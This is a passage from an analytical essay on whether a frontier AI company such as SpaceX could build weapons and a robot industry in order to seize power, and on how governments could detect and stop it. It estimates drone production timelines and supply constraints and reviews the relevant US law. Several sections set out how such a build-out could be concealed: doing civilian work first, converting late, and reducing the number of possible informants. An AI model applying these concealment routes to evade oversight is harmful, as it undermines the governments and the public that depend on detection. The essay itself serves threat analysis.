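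Tesla, a separately listed carmaker that Musk also runs, owns his best-known robot, the humanoid Optimus, and is building a factory for it in Texas. Tesla is a larger manufacturer than SpaceX, with five times its sales in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). If SpaceX wanted thousands of humanoids, it would have to buy them from Tesla or merge with it, and Musk holds a much smaller share of the votes at Tesla than at SpaceX. A merger would put cars, batteries, robots, rockets and frontier models inside one company, which would be much closer to Davidson's industrial giant than anything that exists now.

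The two companies do share a plan for a chip plant, Terafab, which they announced in March 2026. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. In June SpaceX told investors that it and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and had not settled timelines or spending. By August the plan included a site with 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and a first investment of $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Photographs from late September showed concrete foundations and ground still being cleared, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026). *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips.

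Musk often misses his target dates, and advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. If Terafab succeeds, SpaceX would depend less on TSMC. It would still need lithography machines, which print the circuits on the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

### What SpaceX would still need

SpaceX could take some of the steps between a design and a military force more easily than any other AI company. Its Starlink network could carry commands to drones almost anywhere, as it already does for Ukraine's army. Its engineers can guide a falling booster onto a ship at sea and bring a capsule back from orbit, so they know much of what a missile designer knows.

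SpaceX is not known to make warheads, arming devices or attack drones, and its experience with rockets would not help it much with fielding weapons. Falcon rockets carry satellites and astronauts and launch from a few large, well-known pads, several of them on military bases. Each launch needs a federal licence. Starlink needs permission from regulators in the United States and abroad to use radio frequencies, which SpaceX lists among its main business risks.

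That experience does not make testing quick, either. SpaceX first launched Starship, its largest rocket, in 2023 and spent $3 billion on developing it in 2025 alone. By May 2026, Starship had flown 12 tests but had not yet delivered a working payload to orbit. Starship is far more difficult to build than a small drone, so the delay is little evidence of how soon SpaceX could build drones. It is better evidence of how long ambitious weapons would take, which a very capable model might be expected to design.

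### Is money the obstacle?

The largest technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than most governments spend on their armed forces. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, a Fortune article from October 2026, reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested $167.5 billion for weapons and equipment and $143.2 billion for research, development and testing. Together these are less than half of the companies' total, though the Pentagon's later requests are larger.

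Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. If most of the four companies' investment counts as spending on AI, it exceeds the American military research budget too. Edwards reports that the Pentagon wants $30 billion for high-end AI chips in 2027, about a seventh of what Alphabet alone plans to invest in 2026.

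These comparisons make the companies look stronger than they are. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the $740 billion, and much of what they build is for renting to others. The companies have also already committed much of their money. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Above all, a company would start with none of the ships, aircraft, bases and trained people that a country has built up over decades and adds to with each year's military budget.

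Even so, any of the five companies could afford a small force of drones, and the richest might be able to afford a large one. An American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, less than Alphabet plans to invest in an average month. But only one American shipyard builds carriers. It takes about ten years to build each one and sells them to the Navy.

AI companies cannot hurry their suppliers even when buying computing capacity. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub, and has told investors that its customers still want more than it can supply. This is despite Anthropic being one of the biggest customers in that market, where sellers are eager to expand. An AI company trying to buy warheads would be a new customer, and its suppliers would need the government's permission to sell to it.

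A rich company could try to save time by buying an arms manufacturer. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for the owner of Cursor, a tool for writing software, and it could afford a large weapons maker in the same way. It would gain production lines, licences and experienced staff, but the factories' main customer would be the Pentagon. Regulators also consult the Pentagon about mergers among its suppliers, and some of the most important plants are not for sale. For example, the Army owns the Holston plant in Tennessee, the main American source of military high explosives, and a contractor runs it.

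## How long would it take a company to make weapons in quantity?

A rich AI company could pay for weapons long before it could have them. To arm itself alone, it would have to keep its lead in AI for longer than it took to design a weapon, test it, equip a plant and make enough copies. With every period in months, the condition is:

L > D + T + E + N/r

Here L is how long the company keeps its model superiority, D is the time for design, T for testing and E for equipping a plant. N is the number of weapons it needs, and r is how many it can make each month. Fielding the weapons would take additional time.

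L can differ from the lag between companies, because a rival four months behind does not draw level after four months if the leader keeps improving. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly, would widen the gap, but it would have to continue for as long as the factory took. If progress levelled off sooner, the rival would catch up four months later. A host government with an equally good model would then need less time than the company to produce weapons, because it could send improved designs to manufacturers already making its drones.

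Rough estimates for the earlier example of 100,000 small attack drones, in months, are:

| Way of getting a plant | Design | Test | Equip | Make 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American plant | 1–2 | 3–6 | 24 or more | 6–12 | 34 or more |
| Converted American car plant | 1–2 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 6–12 | 16–30 |
| Purchase of a drone maker | 1–2 | 3–6 | 8–16 | 6–12 | 18–36 |
| Contract manufacturer | 1–2 | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–12 | 10–26 |

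*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long the first two kinds of plant take to equip. The other numbers are guesses informed by the Pentagon's drone programme, and they assume that parts and warheads arrive on time. The Pentagon's Gauntlet tests take place only about every six months, but makers don't have to wait for them. A Pentagon official told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that winning makers work with front-line testing units and revise their drones in weekly or monthly cycles. Three to six months would leave room for several of these cycles.

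Even if a better model cut design time to nothing and testing time by half, a company with a converted car plant would still need about 14 to 25 months. Making fewer drones would save only a little more time. A plant of the same size could make Davidson's 10,000 drones in about a month, but the company would first have to design and test them and equip the plant, for a total of 11 to 19 months.

The company could skip most of these steps by ordering existing drones, but these would be no better than the army's, and the company's model superiority would have gained it nothing.

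The number of drones the company needs also depends on the defences they will meet, which improve while the company builds. In 2026, the Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and just over 1,300 long-range attack drones to its Middle East command, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

### Build, buy or hire

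A new plant takes longest to build in the countries where the AI companies are. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is unlimited, but find that similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. Once the building is up, the owner still has the harder work of installing precision machines, proving that they work to tolerance, developing the process and training people to run it.

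Converting an old plant is quicker. Ford refitted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville factory from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Small drones are much simpler than cars, so a company could also start assembling them by hand in rented warehouses within weeks. That would shorten E but lower r, and a company that wants 100,000 drones needs a high r.

Buying a drone maker would bring trained staff, licences and a design that already flies, which might save some of the testing, but no American maker of small attack drones is large enough. Neros Technologies was the fastest of the eleven companies that won orders in the first Gauntlet. Roblin reports that it delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July 2026, roughly 600 a month. At that pace it would need about 14 years to make 100,000. All eleven companies together delivered about 2,500 a month, so a buyer that bought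 all eleven would still need 40 months to make that many unless it enlarged their plants. The table therefore allows two to six months to complete a purchase and another six to ten to expand.

Contract manufacturers, which assemble phones and other electronics that other firms design, seem the fastest option in theory. The biggest assemble hundreds of thousands of phones a day, and a small drone is not much harder to assemble. But the manufacturer would see the whole design and would need its own licences to make weapons. It would probably build the airframes and leave someone else to fit the warheads.

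American drone makers may have far more capacity soon. After the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper. It hopes to reach 150,000 in a single phase of the programme. If a phase lasts six months, that is 25,000 drones a month, enough to fill the company's order of 100,000 in four months. But the Pentagon is paying for this capacity and would get the drones first. Wartime Ukraine already makes more than two million first-person-view drones a year, or 100,000 in under three weeks. A Pentagon official quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) put American output at a fraction of that.

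### Waiting for parts

A drone with four rotors needs four motors, so 100,000 drones need 400,000 motors, along with 100,000 each of batteries, cameras and flight computers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025 and makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a company would need less than one per cent of the world's drone parts.

But the first Gauntlet's winners ran short of parts, because American military drones are not allowed to contain Chinese ones. The Pentagon has been tightening this rule. DefenseScoop reported that, starting with the programme's second phase, the Pentagon expected to refuse drones with motors or batteries from certain foreign sources. If a company had to rely on American parts and built drones no faster than the first winners, production alone would take 40 months, and even the contract manufacturer's total would rise to about four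 years.

Government money is slowly easing the shortage. According to the Department of War, the Army has begun making drone motors in its own depots and arsenals, along with frames at Rock Island in Illinois and batteries at the Red River depot in Texas. Roblin reports that the Pentagon has also lent $800 million to Performance Drone Works in Alabama to produce motors, power systems and cameras. These projects would also help an AI company if it could buy the parts.

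Most drone motors use strong permanent magnets containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes around nine-tenths of the world's supply of these magnets. A company would probably need less than ten tonnes of them for 400,000 small motors, so it could stockpile enough in advance. But in 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and it could refuse to grant the company a licence. A very capable model might design a motor that uses ordinary ferrite magnets, though the motor would be somewhat heavier and a manufacturer would have to tool up to make 400,000 of them.

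Explosives come from even fewer places. At one to two kilograms each, 100,000 warheads would weigh 100 to 200 tonnes. That is a small amount compared with what an army uses in a large war, but only a handful of American plants make military explosives, and new ones are slow to build. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky in late 2024 and did not expect production before 2028. Newer firms may be more flexible. Terrill describes start-ups competing to supply cheap warheads that fit any drone, which would let a company redesign its airframe without waiting for a new warhead.

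### Nine years of Anduril

Anduril is the closest existing thing to an AI company that makes weapons. It started in 2017, built its products around its own software, and has raised billions of dollars from investors. Its first very large factory, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, finished its first aircraft in July 2026, nine years after the company began.

Opening a factory takes less than nine years, since Anduril made other weapons in smaller plants during that time. According to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026), Anduril announced Arsenal-1 in early 2025 with a target date of July 2026. The company met that target. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) puts the cost so far at about $1 billion. Anduril already had a design and a prototype that had flown. Assembly began in March 2026, so the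 company needed about 14 months to equip the plant and four more to finish one aircraft.

The aircraft is the Fury, a pilotless jet that scouts ahead of crewed fighters and can fire missiles. It passes through 22 workstations, the last three only for testing. With one shift of workers, each aircraft moves to the next station every five days, so the line can finish about 50 a year. That is also the company's first goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). With three shifts, the line could make 150 a year.

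Both figures are capacities, and Anduril has not published how many aircraft the plant has finished. The plant had just over 300 of an eventual 4,000 employees in October 2026, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). A jet takes much more work to build than a small attack drone, so the Fury is a better guide to how quickly a company could make the more ambitious weapons that a superior model might design. Anduril's head of production told Janes that the company expected to make 15 times as many units across all its products in 2026 as in 2025. The company did not give the 2025 number, and the total includes new products.

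Anduril deliberately put almost no robots on the Fury production line. John Malone, who runs production of its autonomous aircraft, had worked at Tesla when it tried to automate assembly of the Model 3 car. He told Breaking Defense that the attempt nearly wrecked the launch and that workers ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. He prefers to have people build the first aircraft before deciding which jobs suit a machine. About 30 workers trained in California before moving to Ohio to start the line.

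Malone's experience bears on Davidson's premise that machines could replace the staff who might object. That experience was with the robots of the 2010s, which could only repeat programmed movements. Better robots might adapt when a part did not fit, but a company that wanted to make many weapons quickly with today's machines would hire people.

Anduril is fast partly because its engineers chose aluminium over titanium, commercial parts over custom ones, and shapes that don't need castings or forgings. A superior model could make more design choices like these, and for many weapons at once. It could also speed up the development of production tools. Anduril's staff have built three versions of the cart that holds an unfinished Fury, each taking about eight weeks, and a model might get the cart right on the first or second try.

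The rest of Anduril's speed depends on governments. Ohio's development agency granted the project $310 million (Shillcock, 2026, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*). The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). The federal government will own about 40 per cent of the Maryland shipyard where Anduril plans to build submarine parts (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). A company arming itself against its government would have to match Anduril's pace without this government support.

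### How fast robot production grows

A company could get its drones without owning any robots, but Davidson's industrial giant needs robots to replace most of its workforce. How fast it could grow therefore depends on how fast somebody can make robots.

Denain and Rivière studied comparable cases, both in the recent growth of robot production and in past emergencies that forced factories to make complicated goods much faster. To see what a surge in production would require, they looked at how long factories take to open and compared the parts in each robot with the world's annual output of those parts. They assumed that ordinary people manage and staff the factories, and they left out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligent AI.

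At the growth rate from 2022 to 2025, robot production doubles about every three years on average, but the pace varies widely by type of robot. Makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. Drone production doubles every 33 months, and production of robotic arms, a mature industry, doubles about every eight years. The study treats the humanoid growth rate with caution because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity.

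Emergencies speed up production. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would make production of mature kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months. But the wartime growth came from governments that could order car factories to make tanks. An AI company can offer a carmaker more money but cannot order it to stop making cars. Even with state money and wartime urgency, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

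For humanoids, the tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, and a reducer is a set of gears that turns this into the slow, strong movement of a knee or an elbow. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots. It also uses four reducers of another type, and the world makes about 2 million of those a year, which is enough for the same number of robots. This limit is roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and it assumes that no other buyer gets any reducers.

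A 30-fold rise is about 4.9 doublings. That would take almost 15 years if each doubling took three years, about five years if each took one year, and about two and a half years if each took six months. If humanoids kept up their recent pace, they would reach the limit in 2028.

Reducer makers already plan to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, and according to the study, a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. If such a surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, so even a company that hoped to do without human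 employees would need many at first.

### When robots build robots

These growth rates could change completely once robots can make more robots. Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process the industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. A company can copy a trained AI model at once but has to manufacture every robot, and a complicated factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train.

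Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth in physical output into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Employees might wear cameras and earpieces while AI watches what they do, advises them in real time and reorganises the factory around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of each worker and triple that of each firm. They add another doubling because office workers who lose their jobs to AI would move to manual work. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold.

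This stage needs no new robots, so it matters most to a company that wants weapons quickly. If the first two gains applied to everyone who makes drones and their parts, output would rise sixfold, and making 100,000 drones would take about seven months instead of 40. But the company would direct only its own employees, so a gain that large would also require the makers of motors, magnets and explosives to let its AI run their plants.

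In the second stage, robots take over the physical work and factories build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares output with capital. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so they could replace the whole stock in about two years. Superhuman management might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and including the savings on human engineers and managers shortens it to about one year.

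The note's main text puts the first doublings at around a year each, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The difference matters to a company with a limited lead, because five doublings would take five years at one year each and fifteen at three years each.

Doublings should get quicker with practice. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. In the third stage, very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots might ever double. These animals show only that some complicated things can copy themselves quickly, and nobody knows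 how to build a machine that reproduces as a rat does.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for the middle stage by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that show how many machines and buildings each industry has. Assuming robots and computers replaced workers, he calculated the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if all their output went into expanding production.

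An industry that owns $100 of machinery and each year makes $70 more than it uses up or wears out can grow by 70 per cent a year, doubling in about a year. Binder calculates this growth for every industry at once, so that steel, electricity and machine tools all keep pace. He finds that output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to put up buildings.

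The cost of robots hardly changes the answer. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, which would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years. One reader objected that advanced chips might limit growth because chip plants are complicated and slow to build. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, but he had not studied them separately. The objection is serious for AI companies because nearly all their chips come from TSMC.

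Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and machine tools are scarce. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because it is already large and expensive to expand. If it then doubled every year, a 30-fold rise would take about nine years from the start. The number of robots would grow much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

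Davidson and Hadshar's estimates differ from Binder's mainly because they let technology improve, while Binder keeps the production methods of 2017. Improving technology is how Davidson and Hadshar get from years to weeks, but they say much less about the first few years, whereas Binder follows the slow change from one kind of economy to another. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder calls his fixed-methods assumption too conservative, since a robot economy would not copy methods that companies chose to suit human workers. Denain and Rivière assume neither automated management nor robots that reproduce, so their figures fit the period before an industrial explosion. None of the three studies claims that robots able to do every physical job exist yet.

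They also all describe a country or the world, whereas a company would have to grow inside a country. Suppose it invested $100 billion a year, about half of what Alphabet plans for 2026, in fully automated industry that doubled every year, and reinvested all the output. After three years it would own about $1 trillion of plant. After five it would own about $4.5 trillion, nearly the value of all the equipment and buildings in American manufacturing today. So Davidson's industrial giant is arithmetically possible if full automation arrives and one company then stays ahead for five years. With a lead of one year, the company would own only about $144 billion of new plant, enough for a large business but too little to rival a country.

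Binder discusses the military consequences mainly for states. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and a small country with automated industry could outgun a populous one without it. Numbers might matter less if the weapons were good enough. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

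### Could AI run its own supply chain?

To be safe from an embargo, a company would need machines that could keep running without outside suppliers. Cotra calls the complete version self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that have their own mines, chip plants, power stations and robots, and could keep expanding even if every human died. A company would need much less than this for a coup, but the obstacles to building self-sufficient AI would also slow any company that tried to replace its suppliers with robots.

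In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

They disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their brains, which better AI would fix. Lee points to their bodies as well. Human hands sense touch and control force far better than robot hands do, and people can work for decades and heal when they are hurt. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most businesses, however clever it is. Lee gives the example of Starship, a delivery-robot firm whose simple machines already worked well on pavements six years earlier. The firm has grown a good deal since, but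 its robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid as good as a person to 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

His other objection concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this sort of work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

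Binder argues, in a partial reply to Lee, that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because everyone whose job has been automated can do the remaining tasks. This is persuasive for a whole economy, but it helps a private company less, since those workers would have to be in the right places and willing to work for it. Lee notes that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

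The debaters agree that AI will need fewer people long before it needs none. Lee can imagine humans with cameras and earpieces carrying out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots can replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, nearly all of them outside the AI companies.

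## Could a government notice and stop a company that was arming itself?

A lead over rivals would not be enough for a company that wanted to arm itself alone. It would also have to finish before anyone stopped it. Let B be the time it needs to build and field its weapons, W the time until somebody able to intervene notices, and R the time they then take to act. The company succeeds only if:

B < W + R

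Suppose the company converts a car plant and needs 16 months to make 100,000 small attack drones, the low end of the earlier estimate. If officials notice after nine months and take three more to act, they stop it with four months to spare. If they notice after a year and argue for another six months, they are too late. A response that only slows the company still helps, because it makes B longer.

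The company's time to arm itself and the government's time to notice and stop it both start when the company begins work that makes sense only for weapons. The company therefore gains by doing all the other work first and giving an ordinary business reason for it.

### What a build-out would show

| Sign | Who would see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Planning officials, neighbours, buyers of satellite pictures | A robot factory |
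| Electricity | The utility | A data centre |
| Explosives | Federal inspectors, the few manufacturers | A defence contract, if there is one |
| Imported parts | Customs officers, the exporting country | Delivery drones |
| Hiring | Anyone who reads job advertisements | Robotics research |
| Test flights | The aviation regulator, local residents | Delivery drones, until something explodes |
| Suppliers | Their engineers and sales staff | Any of the above |

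A government would learn very little from tracking the company's spending or electricity use. The drones would cost at most about 2.5 per cent of what SpaceX invested in 2025. Assembling them takes little electricity, and an AI company's data centres already use enormous amounts.

Imports are more revealing, though China might notice them before the United States does. American customs officers could easily assume that 400,000 small motors were for a delivery business, but China asks applicants for its rare-earth export licences who will use the goods and for what. Job advertisements also reveal plans, as OpenAI's did for its robots, and an advertisement for a designer of munition fuses would attract more attention than one for a gear designer.

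Explosives would be the hardest part of an arsenal for an AI company to explain. Federal safety rules would require it to store 100,000 warheads at least several hundred metres from the nearest house, and it would have to detonate some to test them. If the weapons needed no explosives, the government would lose its best clue that the company was arming itself.

Secrecy also depends on how many people know. Suppose that each person who sees something suspicious has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 such people, the chance that nobody reports anything is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 60 per cent. Real people are not independent, since one report can prompt others and people in a crowd can wait for somebody else to speak, but having fewer potential informants still makes secrecy easier, which is why automation matters so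 much to Forethought's argument. However, the company can replace only its own staff, not the customs officers, lorry drivers, explosives inspectors and motor maker's salespeople who might also notice something.

A company could best hide its plans by running a real civilian business and converting it to military use late. Nobody would report a factory for warehouse robots, because there would be nothing wrong with it. In Forethought's scenario, the company begins converting when the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The government is already watching by then, so W is close to zero and the outcome depends on whether the government can act within the few months that conversion takes. The monopoly case itself would be far too slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge did not rule on remedies until September 2025.

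### What American law forbids

Several federal laws apply once a company starts making weapons. The Arms Export Control Act and its regulations require it to register with the State Department, even if it makes only one weapon and never exports anything. Exports need a separate licence, and sharing a weapon's technical data with most foreign nationals counts as an export even if they work in the next office. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a secret weapons programme could easily break the licensing rule early on. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But the registration rule exempts people who make things solely for research and development, so a company might be able to build a prototype without registering.

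The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses explosives manufacturers. Buyers also need a licence or permit, and employees who handle explosives must pass a background check. The ATF has to inspect licence holders at least once every three years. It can inspect more often, but if it keeps to that minimum, a company that began its build-out after passing an inspection could finish before the next one.

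The National Firearms Act classes bombs, and missiles carrying more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive, as "destructive devices". It does not mention drones, but a drone that explodes on its target would be hard to distinguish from a bomb or missile. A licensed manufacturer must notify the ATF of each device by the end of the next working day, so a company that obeyed the law would keep the government informed of how many it had made. Possessing an unregistered device can bring ten years in prison. Contractors working for the armed forces are exempt from parts of the explosives and firearms laws, so a genuine defence contract would make some of this work easier to hide.

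States also ban private armies. In 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 armed members of a German workers' militia through Chicago, and an Illinois court fined him $10. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled that the right to bear arms did not stop a state from forbidding people to organise, drill or parade as a military company without permission. The Court confirmed in 2008 that the Constitution allows such bans, and more than half the states have one.

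These state laws fit an AI company badly because legislators wrote them for men who drill or parade with rifles, not for a warehouse of autonomous drones. The federal weapons laws would still apply, but they cover weapons and weapons data, and a company may lawfully own general-purpose robots, empty factory space and a model that could design a missile. American law therefore strictly regulates the last stage of a build-out but restricts little of what a company does in the years before it.

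### Taking control of a company

Governments can also use economic powers, and the best known is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use on Anthropic in early 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining parts:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
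- Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including voluntary agreements with industry.

A president could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to deprive a company of parts, but not to close it down. The government could order motors, batteries or chips for itself and require suppliers to fill its orders before the company's. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Deliberately disobeying an order carries at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which would be unlikely to deter somebody planning a coup.

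The Act can also help officials get information from companies. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 order to place requirements on developers of powerful models, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Companies had to tell the government about large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act. It has done so at least 53 times but let the Act lapse from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably place new orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional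 Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend it to 2031. The bill would also require a president to declare an emergency before using Title I, which would add a step to R.

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let this power expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had limited what a president could seize without authorization from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and less than two months after Truman's order, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Truman returned the mills.

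A president who simply ordered soldiers into an AI company's data centres would probably lose in court for the same reason. But a president still has some narrower powers. For example, the Military Selective Service Act lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain compulsory orders for the armed forces.

But *Youngstown* protects companies that have obeyed the law. Agents with evidence of unregistered bombs can get a search warrant from a judge within hours, then seize the bombs and arrest the people responsible. It would be harder to stop a company that has a vast robot workforce but no weapons yet, even if officials have begun to fear its chief executive. The president would have no clear power to seize the company and would need a new law from Congress.

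### Data centres cannot hide

A company's computers are much easier to find than its drones. Officials already know where SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II are. A data centre needs power from the grid or a gas pipeline, as well as cooling and a constant supply of spare parts. Officials with a court order could cut off any of these. They could also go to the companies that rent data centres to Anthropic or OpenAI.

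AI companies also depend on Taiwanese chip plants, and a company's own government could stop new chips from reaching it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could protect a national AI project, predicts that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, though it raises the issue because of the risk of Chinese sabotage.

Shutting down data centres works best before the company has built an arsenal. It would end the research of millions of AI workers at once, but a copy of the model might fit on a few portable drives and run slowly on a small number of servers elsewhere. Drones that already had their software on board would keep working, so a government that acted late would also have to deal with the company's weapons.

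The drones would probably need radio links, which a president may be able to shut down. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows a president to close or take over radio stations in a national emergency. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, lists this section among the less promising federal powers for dealing with AI risks. It is poorly suited to regulating a model, but it might work better for shutting down a company's transmitters, and SpaceX has more of those than anyone else.

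### Could the company leave?

A company might try to move to a friendlier country if it feared its host government. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes technology companies planning data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where electricity is plentiful and regulation is light.

The United States has considerable control over such moves. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries, including those two. Its rules can also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their manufacture uses American technology. But governments can loosen these rules when they want the business, so a company might get its chips abroad before anyone suspected it. The company would also need an arms export licence to take weapons designs with it, and its American employees would generally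 need approval to help build weapons in another country.

Moving would also take time, and a company that spent two years opening new data centres might lose its lead. In the new country, it would still face a government with police and an army, perhaps one less constrained by courts. A small state might welcome the company as a source of weapons, but the company would then no longer be acting alone.

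SpaceX hopes to put data centres in orbit eventually, but it would still launch them from licensed pads. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in space.

### The case that the state steps in first

Sceptics think people who write about AI often underestimate governments by picturing a contest between companies. To win such a contest permanently, a company would have to stop everyone else from building an equally powerful AI. That would mean overruling every government, and sceptics think governments would not allow it.

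In *The Three Filters*, Alex Amadori argues that no private company will ever complete a superintelligent AI and keep it. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI development. He reasons that superintelligence would give its owner an unbeatable advantage, so anyone powerful who understands this will try to take it. The company's own government might seize the project, or leave the chief executive in office and have military staff supervise the work. If that government is too slow, he argues, a foreign one will steal the technology and sabotage the company.

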